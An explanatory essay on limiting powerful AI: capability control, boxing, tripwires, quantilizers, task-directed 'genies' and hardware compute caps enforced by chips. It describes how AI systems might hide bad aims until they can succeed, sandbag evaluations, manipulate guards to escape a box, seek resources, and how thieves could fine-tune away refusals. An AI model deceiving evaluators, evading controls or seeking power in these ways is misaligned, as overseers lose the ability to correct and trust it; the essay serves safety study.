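# Can powerful AI be limited so that it cannot be turned to catastrophic ends?

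## What a limited AI is and what it is asked to do

A limited AI, or bounded AI, is an AI system with justified upper bounds on what it can do, low enough to rule out a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The bounds need more justification than a clean record, since a system may have done no harm so far only because nobody has yet used it for harm.

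For a long time developers had little need to think about such bounds, because they built each AI system for one task, such as playing a game or forecasting the weather, and that task limited what the system could do. They now train general-purpose models on very broad collections of data, and a single model may write software, answer questions about virology and operate other programs. The leading companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people at all of it. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observed that the biggest laboratories had no interest in systems made safe by their bounds, because they expected the largest benefits from AGI and superintelligence. He proposes limited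 AI as an alternative in case nobody slows that development or learns in time how to make an arbitrarily strong AI safe.

### Capability control and alignment

Researchers divide the ways of making an AI safe into two broad families. Alignment means making a system's aims match what its developers or users intend. Capability control means making the system unable to do certain things. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* describes alignment as restricting what an AI wants to do and capability control as restricting what it can do.

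Limiting an AI's abilities is attractive when nobody can be sure of its aims. Developers cannot currently read a model's aims from its internal workings with any confidence. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, because a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it had a chance to succeed. If the system's abilities are limited, the safety argument doesn't have to depend on its aims. A system that cannot design a dangerous pathogen will not produce one, whether through malice, through a misunderstanding or on somebody's orders.

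The last of those cases matters as much as the first two. An AI perfectly aligned with its user will help that user carry out a massacre if the user wants one. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests. But whether a model should refuse often depends on context, because an explanation that suits a classroom may be harmful elsewhere, and attackers have exploited that dependence. For this reason, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that capability control should be a goal separate from alignment. Under their proposal, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be out of bounds in every context, no matter who asks or what reason they give.

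Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would keep its own harmful abilities in check, making separate limits redundant. They reply that a hard limit serves as a backstop if alignment fails, which seems right as long as nobody can verify that alignment has succeeded. The second objection is harder to answer. Some researchers hold that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove a hazardous ability without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult and aim instead to make the ability harder to get at, which would defeat most realistic attackers. They do not claim that this would defeat an adversary with unlimited resources and full access to the model and its training data.

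Capability control is also incompatible with superintelligence. Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than people at every cognitive task, so an AI kept weak at some of them would not be a superintelligence. He expects such limits to matter most for less capable systems, including specialised ones that might later help people deal with stronger ones.

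### Bostrom's list of methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the division between the two families. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on what he calls the control problem. In a summary of the chapter on the site of the technology-ethics institute IEET, John Danaher explains that Bostrom starts from two relationships in which one party has to rely on another. A sponsor, perhaps a government, hires engineers and wants them to serve its interests. The engineers in turn build an AI and want it to pursue the goals they have chosen. Bostrom regards the first as an ordinary management problem and the second as the new and dangerous one. He lists four methods of capability control for the second.

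Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world. Engineers can do this physically, by leaving out robotic arms and blocking radio signals, or by limiting the flow of information, in the extreme case to typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom doubts that either kind of box would hold a superintelligence, partly because a person has to guard it and people can be manipulated.

Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. In one version, the system values secret strings of numbers that its operators hand out as rewards. The first string brings 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever have, the second brings 99% of what remains, and so on, which leaves the system almost nothing to gain from long-range schemes. If disobeying carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, a system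 that maximises its expected reward will cooperate. One of Bostrom's own doubts about this method is that the system might come to distrust the people who administer the rewards and take dangerous precautions against them.

Tripwires are tests and detectors that lead the operators to shut a project down if, for example, the system tries to communicate with the outside or improves suspiciously fast at some skill. Impatient developers may weaken them if they go off too often.

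The remaining method, stunting, is an early version of the built-in limits that later writers propose. Engineers stunt a system by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting the data it can process. Bostrom sees a dilemma in this, because too much stunting produces just another piece of dumb software, while too little leaves the system able to overcome its handicaps. Restricting the data also may not work, since a sufficiently intelligent system that has seen only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a good deal about the rest of the world from them.

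### Where a limit can sit

Later proposals put the limit in one of four places. The first is the system's goals and the effort it spends on them. Its designers give it a small task and try to make it content with a good enough result, so that it has no reason to gather resources or act on a large scale. Bostrom calls a closely related idea domesticity, but he files it under motivation selection, his name for the other family. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher's companion piece, shows why, since the method works only if the system's understanding of a small impact matches ours. A limit on goals is thus a partial exception to the rule that limits hold whatever a system's aims, because the limit is itself an aim.

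The second place to limit an AI is its computing resources. A developer can use less computation to train a model, or run the finished model on fewer or slower chips. The third is its knowledge or domain. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or build a system for only one field. Mateusz's example of a single-field system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has been very useful to biologists and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

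The fourth place is the set of actions the system can take. Its operators may withhold internet access, filter its answers or require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. These limits leave the model's abilities intact. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing an ability, which keeps it from showing, and removing it. Controls around a model can only suppress abilities. The evidence Siddiqui and colleagues review suggests that most training that teaches a model to refuse also only suppresses abilities. Even methods meant to remove an ability have sometimes left traces from which it later came back.

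A single design can apply limits in several of these places. Mateusz sketches a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for candidate drugs and tests them on cells. It would understand chemistry and experimental design, but it would lack a good model of human psychology, which it could otherwise use to manipulate the staff, and the computer engineering skills it would need to copy itself elsewhere. Someone outside the system, or a non-AI program, would check every experiment before it ran.

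### Who might repurpose a system

Repurposing means using a system for ends that its limits were supposed to exclude. Four parties might do this, each with different access to the system.

Outside users have the least access, since they can only send requests and read the replies. Filters and access rules apply to them directly, but the filters are programs that estimate whether a text is harmful, and they can be wrong.

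Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is in a stronger position because they can run the model on other machines, without the provider's filters and monitoring. They can also alter it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), which may weaken its refusals or restore an ability that its makers had suppressed. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the same situation for models whose weights the developer publishes. They consider control over the original training data the most robust defence in that case, because it leaves the least to recover.

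The holder is the person, company or state that controls the system and can change its settings. A holder has the weights lawfully, and usually has the training data, computers and engineers as well. It can switch off a filter, replace a modest goal with an ambitious one or train a stronger successor. Siddiqui and colleagues make no promises against an adversary similar to this. Bostrom's first relationship is close to this problem but doesn't cover it. He asks how a sponsor can make its engineers serve its interests, while the danger here is that they serve those interests very well.

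Finally, the system itself may pursue ends that nobody gave it. Restricting the actions it is permitted to take can protect against this, provided the system is too weak to find a way around the restriction. A limit on its goals does not help if training failed to instil those goals.

A limit that stops one of these parties may therefore not stop another. An output filter can stop a user from obtaining a pathogen's design, but it does not stop a thief. A small, easily satisfied goal may keep the system from scheming, although the holder can rewrite that goal. Missing knowledge hinders all four parties at first, but anyone with the weights and the right data can try to restore it.

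### The two requirements

A limited AI has to be useful as well as safe, which a pocket calculator already is, because other developers may build an AI without limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, raises the worry that boxes, stunting and tripwires only delay the problem, and that an unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

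To solve the problem of AI catastrophe, a limited AI must be unable to cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it, and able to carry out a protective task, one that would stop a later, unsafe AI from causing a catastrophe. An example would be repairing the world's software before such an AI can break into it, if the repairs were thorough enough. The most demanding version is what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", a single decisive protective task carried out with a powerful AI.

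Suppose that a single number measures a system's ability. Write P for the least ability that suffices for protection and D for the least ability that suffices for catastrophe. A system with ability A is sufficient if A is at least P, and safe if A is below D. Both conditions hold together only when

P ≤ A < D,

and a value of A that meets them exists only if P is below D.

As an invented example, if protection requires a capability of P = 40 and destruction requires D = 60, a system at 50 can protect without being able to destroy. If P is 70 and D is still 60, no system can do this. A system at 55 can do neither, one at 65 can cause a catastrophe but not avert one, and one at 75 can do both.

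The words "in anyone's hands" make D the lowest of four thresholds, one for each party. Suppose catastrophe takes an ability of 80 for an outside user working through filters, 75 for the system acting alone, 65 for a thief, and 60 for a holder with money and staff. D is then 60, and it would stay at 60 even if better filters raised the outside user's threshold to 90. A must include ability that could be added later, so if fine-tuning can add 15 points, a system that leaves the laboratory at 50 must be assessed at 65.

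Abilities are also hard to measure. If tests place a system at 50, give or take 15 points, the range from 40 to 60 is too narrow for anyone to be confident that the system meets either requirement. A model may also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Siddiqui and colleagues list as an open problem how to certify that a model lacks an ability when testers have only seen that the model didn't show it. Mateusz would therefore add a second layer wherever the bound is in doubt, with people watching the system closely enough to interrupt it before the damage grows. That helps only if the harm becomes noticeable in time and the person watching wants to prevent it.

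Mateusz describes a similar "Goldilocks Zone" between a threshold of benefit and a threshold of catastrophe. His lower threshold, unlike P, is the ability to deliver a large share of the benefits of superintelligence. AlphaFold already delivers benefits within safe bounds, but it does nothing to stop somebody else's unsafe AI. A limited AI could therefore be profitable and well worth having while providing far too little protection against unsafe AI.

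His account also suggests why P and D may lie close together. He calls a field high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that do great damage. Virology is the usual example of such dual use, since the knowledge used to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. He also counts the use of AI on problems too hard for people to solve unaided as a high-risk field, and many protective tasks seem to belong there. But real abilities vary along many dimensions, which a single scale doesn't show, so a system could in principle be strong in the abilities needed for protection and weak in those needed to cause a catastrophe.

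The scale also obscures the fact that P and D depend on the world around a machine and are not fixed properties of it. Better defences against epidemics or break-ins would raise D, because an attacker would need more ability to get through them. P depends on the opponent, so a limited AI that can hold off one year's unsafe systems may be too weak for the next year's.

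## The case for limiting an AI's goals and effort

Yudkowsky's case for a limited AI starts with the situation facing whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Doing nothing is dangerous because other developers are close behind, and one of them may soon release an AI that destroys the world. Using the new AGI is also dangerous because its builders cannot be sure that they have made it safe, and the danger grows with its power. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that follow it from destroying the world six months later. That means keeping its ability only just above P, the minimum needed for this protection.

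Yudkowsky judges the danger of a plan by the thinking it requires of the AI, not by how risky its physical steps look. Persuading every government to close its AI projects might take only conversation, but the AI would need great skill at predicting and influencing people. Manufacturing a new material in tanks of corrosive chemicals looks more dangerous but might require only chemistry, so by his measure it could well be the safer plan.

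The same rule applies to individual steps in the AI's reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that searches every field it knows for strategies to reach a goal. He considers such a search dangerous but thinks it may sometimes be necessary. For routine work, he would limit the AI to searching a single field. Searches across all fields would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to approve each one and check its results before the AI continued.

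### Genies and sovereigns

*Task-directed AGI*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the kind of system that fits the minimality principle. It follows a series of orders from people and can finish each one with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. People might order a genie to find a cure for a particular cancer, and it would hand over the cure and stop. A sovereign would have some broader aim, such as human flourishing, and would decide for itself whether curing cancer was the best thing to do next.

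Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they meant, both before and during a task, if it notices that the order is ambiguous. Its users have to describe only the task and the ways it must not go wrong, which is hard for "cure cancer" but probably easier than describing everything people value. A genie could also, in principle, get by with only the power its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, since more ability would always serve an open-ended goal.

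Arbital estimates that building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the task from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act. A genie also creates an ongoing moral hazard, because the people who give it orders face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they use it. Yudkowsky advises researchers to think about sovereigns first. He expects people who start with genies to dismiss problems too early, and those who start with sovereigns to produce a fuller list of problems, which they can then check against each genie design.

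Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the approach as "don't run the search" rather than "make sure the search returns the correct answer". A capable AI finds a plan by searching through many candidates and comparing their expected results. If some candidates involve deceiving its operators, its makers could try to perfect its goals, or the checks on its output, so that it never chooses one. This gets harder as the search gets stronger, because a stronger search finds more plans that satisfy the goal as written but defeat its purpose. The makers could instead build the AI so that it never searches among such plans. Its goals might still contain errors, but it would not search hard enough to exploit them.

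### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky's articles propose several ways to keep an AI's goals and effort small, and present them all as open problems. The most general is mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint the car and stop, without working further for a tiny gain in its score.

Giving the AI a goal that it can satisfy completely does not necessarily limit its effort. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Further pink cars would add nothing to the score, but the AI can never be quite certain that a car is pink, and it ranks a 0.9999 probability of success above a 0.999 probability. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected score.

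A less naive rule lets the AI accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The AI may paint the car and stop, but it may also choose a plan that scores 0.99999999, which also passes. It might turn itself into a maximizer, an AI that always takes the option with the highest expected score, or build a separate maximizer to do the job. Arbital compares this to a very clever, lazy person who builds an AGI because that takes less effort than doing the work. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an AI that follows it would not choose to switch to a different rule or hand its work to a system that follows one. The 0.95 rule is not reflectively stable, and Arbital considers reflective stability the key unsolved part of mild optimization.

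A low-impact AI tries to avoid large effects of any kind. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines an AI that fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods inhabited areas. Its programmers could teach it that floods are bad, but they would have to foresee every other kind of harm too. Yudkowsky hopes that "big" will prove much simpler to define than "bad", so that an AI that avoids big effects, or asks before causing them, will also avoid the bad ones. But "big" is still hard to define safely, because an AI that tries to change as little as possible might freeze everything around it, alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done, or cancel out the benefits of the task.

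Mild optimization would help limit an AI's impact. An AI that tries as hard as it can to reduce its impact to zero is likely to find any flaw in how its designers measured impact, while one that stops once its impact is fairly low is less likely to do so.

Low impact is hard to reconcile with protection, however, because preventing every later unsafe AI from causing a catastrophe would be among the largest changes anyone has ever made to the world. An AI could keep the side effects small and ask its users to approve the main effect, but the safety of the main effect would then depend on the users' judgement. Yudkowsky also wants an abort button that would stop a plan safely at any point. If the AI were building nanomachines, the button would have to switch off the nanomachines as well as the AI.

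Conservative concepts limit how far an AI generalises from examples. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simple rule "all odd numbers" fits, but so does "all odd numbers between 3 and 19", which admits far fewer new cases. Yudkowsky wants the AI to prefer the narrower kind of rule. An AI that has seen twenty burritos should then make another very much like them, and so avoid making a poisonous one even if it has never been shown a poisonous burrito labelled as wrong. He extends the idea to plans, so that the AI would cook the burrito rather than assemble it with nanotechnology. This should work well where people can supply plenty of good examples, but they have no such supply for preventing an AI catastrophe.

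The last device is a ban on modelling human minds in any detail. Arbital calls a system with this limit a behaviorist genie. It might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology, yet know very little about how people think. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows the appeal. A user presses a button whenever the AI presents a strawberry. An AI that studied the user's psychology might learn to get the button pressed without presenting any strawberries. One that could not model the user would have much more trouble doing so. But it would also be worse at anticipating what people would object to, so its users would have to specify and check more.

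These methods are only partly capability control. Arbital counts the ban on modelling minds as a limit on ability, and mild optimization as another, very general one. It calls low impact a hybrid of limitation and alignment, because a successful penalty on impact would make the AI not want to carry out large plans.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined a form of mild optimization precisely enough to prove things about it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also describes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which assigns a probability to each action the system could take. For example, γ might describe how likely a person would be to take each action in the same situation. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well it expects them to serve its stated goal.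 It then keeps the best fraction q, measured by probability under γ, and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the ten best and chooses each with probability 1 in 10, where γ gave it 1 in 1,000. Each has become 100 times as likely, and 100 is 1/q. No action can gain more than that. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

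Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The bound also applies to the outcomes of actions. An outcome that has probability p under γ has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. If a human trader would crash the stock market in one decision in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 based on the trader's behaviour would crash it in at most one decision in 10,000. This holds even if the quantilizer's designers wrote the goal so badly that a crash counts as a success.

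Taylor's guarantee about harm follows directly. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm done by action a. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q, that sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm under γ. The expected harm of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the limit for one that picks from the top 1% is 100 times.

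Taylor also showed that quantilizing obtains the most expected utility of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. A strategy that exceeds this cap has a weaker guarantee, because an action it raises above the cap might be the one that carries all the hidden harm. Quantilizing also guards better than the 0.95 rule against building a maximizer. If people almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, γ gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by no more than a factor of 1/q.

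*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any particular apple. Someone who searches as hard as possible for an extreme apple, however, may end up choosing only among bad ones. The safety of a random pick depends on what is in the heap, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. A distribution that weights every option equally, for instance, gives seizing resources the same probability as any other option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with this uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyses.

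The guarantee also assumes that the harms missing from the stated goal are not offset by equally large hidden benefits. Carey (2019) dropped this assumption in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* If people's ordinary actions sometimes do enormous unseen good and sometimes enormous unseen harm, and the two cancel out on average, a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. A good average under γ would then guarantee nothing. Carey proved that in this case only plain imitation of γ keeps a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, he argues that a fully general, autonomous task should be modeled this way because its consequences can spread so far.

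Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer environments, where each system saw recordings of people playing and received a misleading score to pursue. In one, the designer wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. A system trained purely to maximise that score leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, a maximizer could run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments by the designer's true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a game about driving a car up a hill. Pinball was the only environment where Taylor's assumptions held, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

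Building a powerful quantilizer would be harder. A developer could approximate one by drawing 100 proposals from a model of human behaviour and carrying out the one with the highest score, which makes no proposal more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model. But the model would have to represent people accurately, including the rare actions that matter most for safety. In a discussion of a later proposal for risk-averse AIs, published by the research organisation Forethought, one of the proposers called training a quantilizer an open problem.

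### Rare protective acts

The bound on harmful outcomes applies equally to helpful ones. If a protective act has probability r under the base distribution, a quantilizer will perform it with probability at most r/q. When r is one in a million and q is 0.01, that probability is at most 1 in 10,000, so the system would almost certainly fail to protect anyone. This is the same bound as in the stock market crash example.

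Its developers could lower q, but to give the protective act even a one-in-two chance, they would need a q of no more than two in a million. A catastrophic act that was also one in a million under γ could then have a probability of up to one in two. That act might score too low on the stated goal ever to be chosen, but then safety would depend on the stated goal, and quantilizing was meant to remove the need to trust that goal.

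In general, if the protective act is to have probability s, then q can be at most r/s, and the ceiling on the catastrophic act can be no lower than

s × p/r.

The result therefore depends on how common catastrophic acts are under γ compared with protective ones. If the protective act has a base probability of one in a thousand and the catastrophe one in a billion, a q of 0.002 allows the protective act a probability of up to one in two and limits the catastrophe to at most one in two million. The developers could look for a base distribution with such a favourable ratio, perhaps by modelling specialists who already work on protection instead of people in general. But if those specialists use techniques that also serve an attacker, the base probability of catastrophe may rise along with that of protection.

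Splitting the work into small steps can help with some kinds of work. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the system makes one choice after another. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten choices can become ten billion times as likely as it was under γ, so a series of fairly ordinary steps can add up to an extraordinary plan, good or bad. Repairing software is a more favourable case. If a thousand repairs each have a small expected harm k under γ, and earlier repairs don't make later ones more dangerous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10,000k of expected harm in total. Quantilizing therefore suits protection made up of many ordinary tasks much better than it suits a pivotal act, which nobody has ever performed. Carey thought "the jury is still out", though he hoped that some potentially pivotal tasks could be quantilized.

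### Two obstacles

Arbital names two obstacles to limiting an AGI in any of these ways. One is that more power helps with almost any goal. An AI that wants to paint cars pink would do it more reliably with more paint, more robots, faster computers and a better understanding of the world. Yudkowsky wants a genie to control no more resources than its task requires and to ask before it develops new technology. But every subtask that would go better with more power gives the AI a reason to acquire it, so its designers would have to counter such reasons throughout its planning. A ban on buying computers does little good if the AI can rent them or make its own programs more efficient.

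The other obstacle is that a general AI has no separate module for each ability. Engineers writing modules by hand could make a system good with cars and poor with planes. A general architecture learns about both through the same mechanisms, and much of what it learns about engines and materials applies to either. Arbital expresses particular doubt about proposals to curb an AI's ambition by leaving out "drive" or "emotion", because an AI that picks the plan with the highest expected utility can seek resources without either. Before trying to leave out an ability, designers would have to know which abilities can be separated, and finding out would partly require experiments.

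The second obstacle is most serious for the behaviorist genie. People are part of the world it has to act in, and an AI that can learn physics from observation can presumably learn some psychology the same way. Mild optimization and low impact avoid this obstacle because they limit how the AI uses its abilities and don't require its makers to remove any. But they face the first obstacle, because they work only if the restraint applies to all of the AI's planning and to any other systems it builds.

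### Christiano's objection

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more practical objection in his discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital. A genie needs a person to make every medium-term and long-term decision, and Christiano thought this would soon become impractical. The human effort required could increase by far more than a hundredfold. To make a good decision about a complicated project, users would need advice from other AI systems, which would also need people to make decisions for them, so the demands on people would multiply at each level.

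Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say. He proposed altering any genie that is safe with human involvement so that it consults a person only occasionally, and otherwise guesses the person's answer and acts on it. He argued that the altered genie could fail catastrophically only if the original would have done so or if it guessed wrongly. He did not expect wrong guesses to be catastrophic usually, because a system would have to be glaringly wrong about people to predict that a user would give an order that foreseeably kills them. Subtler mistakes would lead to ordinary regrettable results. He made an exception for an AI that makes bizarre predictions because it believes it is in a simulation.

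Yudkowsky answered that predicting people well enough is probably the harder problem. A conservative, low-impact genie might safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He largely accepted that a genie with reliable predictions of its users could skip most of the consultations. But he expected most genies worth building to lack such predictions at the most important moments.

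He gave an example of how a reasonable prediction can go wrong. A person looks into nine barrels, sees red balls in each and says "red" every time. The AI, which cannot look inside, predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but the balls are white. The mistake is obvious to the person, who can see them. Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose a person would give some vital warning about once in every hundred rounds of instructions. The best prediction for any single round is that they will not give it, so an AI that predicted each round separately might never receive the warning.

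The two also disagreed about whether designers should work directly on devices such as low impact. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano argued for treating nearly all of them as learning problems, in which people reject plans with huge side effects and the AI learns to avoid such plans. He pointed out that hand-coded solutions have a poor record against learned ones. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would find out who was right until the AI was doing something critical, since a simple system might appear to learn the concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training. He did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

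Christiano's objection is strongest against a genie that has to compete with less restricted AIs across a whole economy, where waiting for human approval at every step would be a serious disadvantage. A genie that repairs a fixed set of programs needs far fewer decisions from its users, many of which they could make in advance. One that has to watch for unsafe AIs year after year would need new instructions whenever its opponents changed their methods. If it were also a behaviorist genie, it could not predict what its users would say instead of asking them, because its makers would have withheld the knowledge of minds needed to do so.

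## The case for limiting hardware, computation and speed

A limit on an AI's hardware, unlike a limit on its goals, does not depend on how well its training went. A processor that can perform at most a trillion operations a second will not perform two trillion, whatever program it runs. An inspector can also count processors without understanding the model that runs on them. Advanced chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

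### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) makes the most literal proposal of this kind. "Artificial stupidity" means deliberate mistakes programmed into machines that deal with people. Chatbots make typing errors to pass for human, and enemies in video games miss their first shot to give the player time to react. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose similar handicaps for safety. They would estimate how much a human brain can store and process, and give a general AI no more than that, so that it is about as capable as an average person, or less.

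They cite estimates that the brain holds at most 10¹⁵ bits, but recommend far less storage for an AI because a computer may store knowledge more compactly. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe. That is roughly the size of the compressed text of English Wikipedia, and a system that could always access all of it might already surpass people. They would also restrict the system's working memory to a few items at a time, make it take about a tenth of a second to process a complex image, and slow its decisions as the number of alternatives grows.

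Processing speed is harder to match to a person's. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles, but the brain does far more in parallel. A conventional computer slowed to the brain's rate might not be able to think in real time. Counting total operations avoids this problem, but the estimates for the brain cited by Trazzi and Yampolskiy run from 100 million operations a second to 10¹⁷, a billion times as many. The brain's methods may also be inefficient, in which case an AI could outthink a person with fewer operations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that a limit on operations is not enough by itself.

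Their most important caveat is that an AI on limited hardware could still be "qualitatively superintelligent". Following Bostrom, they distinguish an AI that thinks faster than people, which slow hardware prevents, from one that thinks better. It is plausible that a hardware-limited system could think better than people, since two mathematicians with similar brains can differ enormously in what they can prove.

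Like Yudkowsky's genie, the AI might also acquire more computing power or improve its own code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid it to rewrite its code, and would perhaps encrypt the code as well. They don't expect the AI to talk anyone into removing these restrictions, because an AI of human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion. But this assumes that the limits have already kept it at human level. Even then, it could persuade someone, as human swindlers do.

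Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also add some human biases. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, might spoil an AI's attempt at a takeover, though it would presumably also spoil a plan to protect the world. They acknowledge that general AI may not be possible under such heavy constraints. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte. That is a hundred times Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit, so a leading model would not fit, though smaller and weaker ones do.

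### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, would limit the whole industry and not just one machine. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to impose two legal caps on computation, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The first would limit the total computation behind any output of an AI model, including both training and running the model, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The second would limit the speed of any AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running constantly at that speed would reach the first cap in about 116 days.

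Aguirre's cap on total computation was higher than the amount used for any AI trained by the time he wrote. His speed limit is a thousand times the highest estimate of the brain's speed that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite. He intends the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he says that a computation limit, unless quite low, is unlikely to stop a dangerous AGI. For weaker systems he relies on licensing and legal liability, which would be strictest for any AI that combines high intelligence, autonomy and generality. He would prefer developers to build tools that lack at least one of these three traits.

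A developer could get around a limit on computation by spreading the work over several models, so the method of counting matters. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the output, including data preparation and any fine-tuning. If a small model learned from a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, the larger model's training counts too.

### How chips would enforce the caps

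Part of the enforcement would happen in the chips themselves. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* describes a scheme in which every AI chip contains a secret key for signing messages, so that others can check which chip a message came from. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, can remotely limit how the chip is used. Phone makers already use similar features to lock stolen phones.

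Allow-listed connections limit how many chips can work together. The governor gives each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with. The chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect and refuses those not on its list. If the lists divide the chips into closed groups of 1,000, nobody can join two groups into a larger cluster. This restricts training because the chips that train a large model currently have to exchange data at very high speed. The restriction would weaken if developers learned to train across many small, distant clusters, and Barnett reports that leading companies still publish research on how to do this.

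A speed governor can build on these lists. By Aguirre's rough figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a closed group of that size can go no faster, and reaching his speed cap would take about 100,000 of them. Metering is more flexible. The cluster reports how much computation it has done and requests permission to do more. The governor sends back a signed licence for a fixed amount, and the chips stop once they have used it up. If each licence covers 10²² FLOP and the governor issues one every 100 seconds, the average speed cannot exceed 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The governor can turn the system off by withholding the next licence.

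Attested training provides evidence of how a developer made a model. During training, the hardware records the code, the data and the number of operations, and signs the record cryptographically. The developer hands over this record with the finished model. A regulator can check the signatures and compare the number of operations with the cap, without relying on the developer's word.

The governor also has to locate the chips. It can send a chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than about 150 kilometres away.

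Aguirre thinks this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. He believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Barnett is more cautious and says monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes until they can withstand attacks by states.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits computation, which is only a proxy for ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Hooker's objection that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so they need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C buys as much ability as

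C × gᵗ

would have bought at the start. At 3x a year, a fixed cap buys after three years what 27 times the computation bought at the start. At 6x a year, it buys what 216 times the computation did.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give 6x as their central estimate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and related ability to training computation F by the equation

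ability = k log F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained by one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

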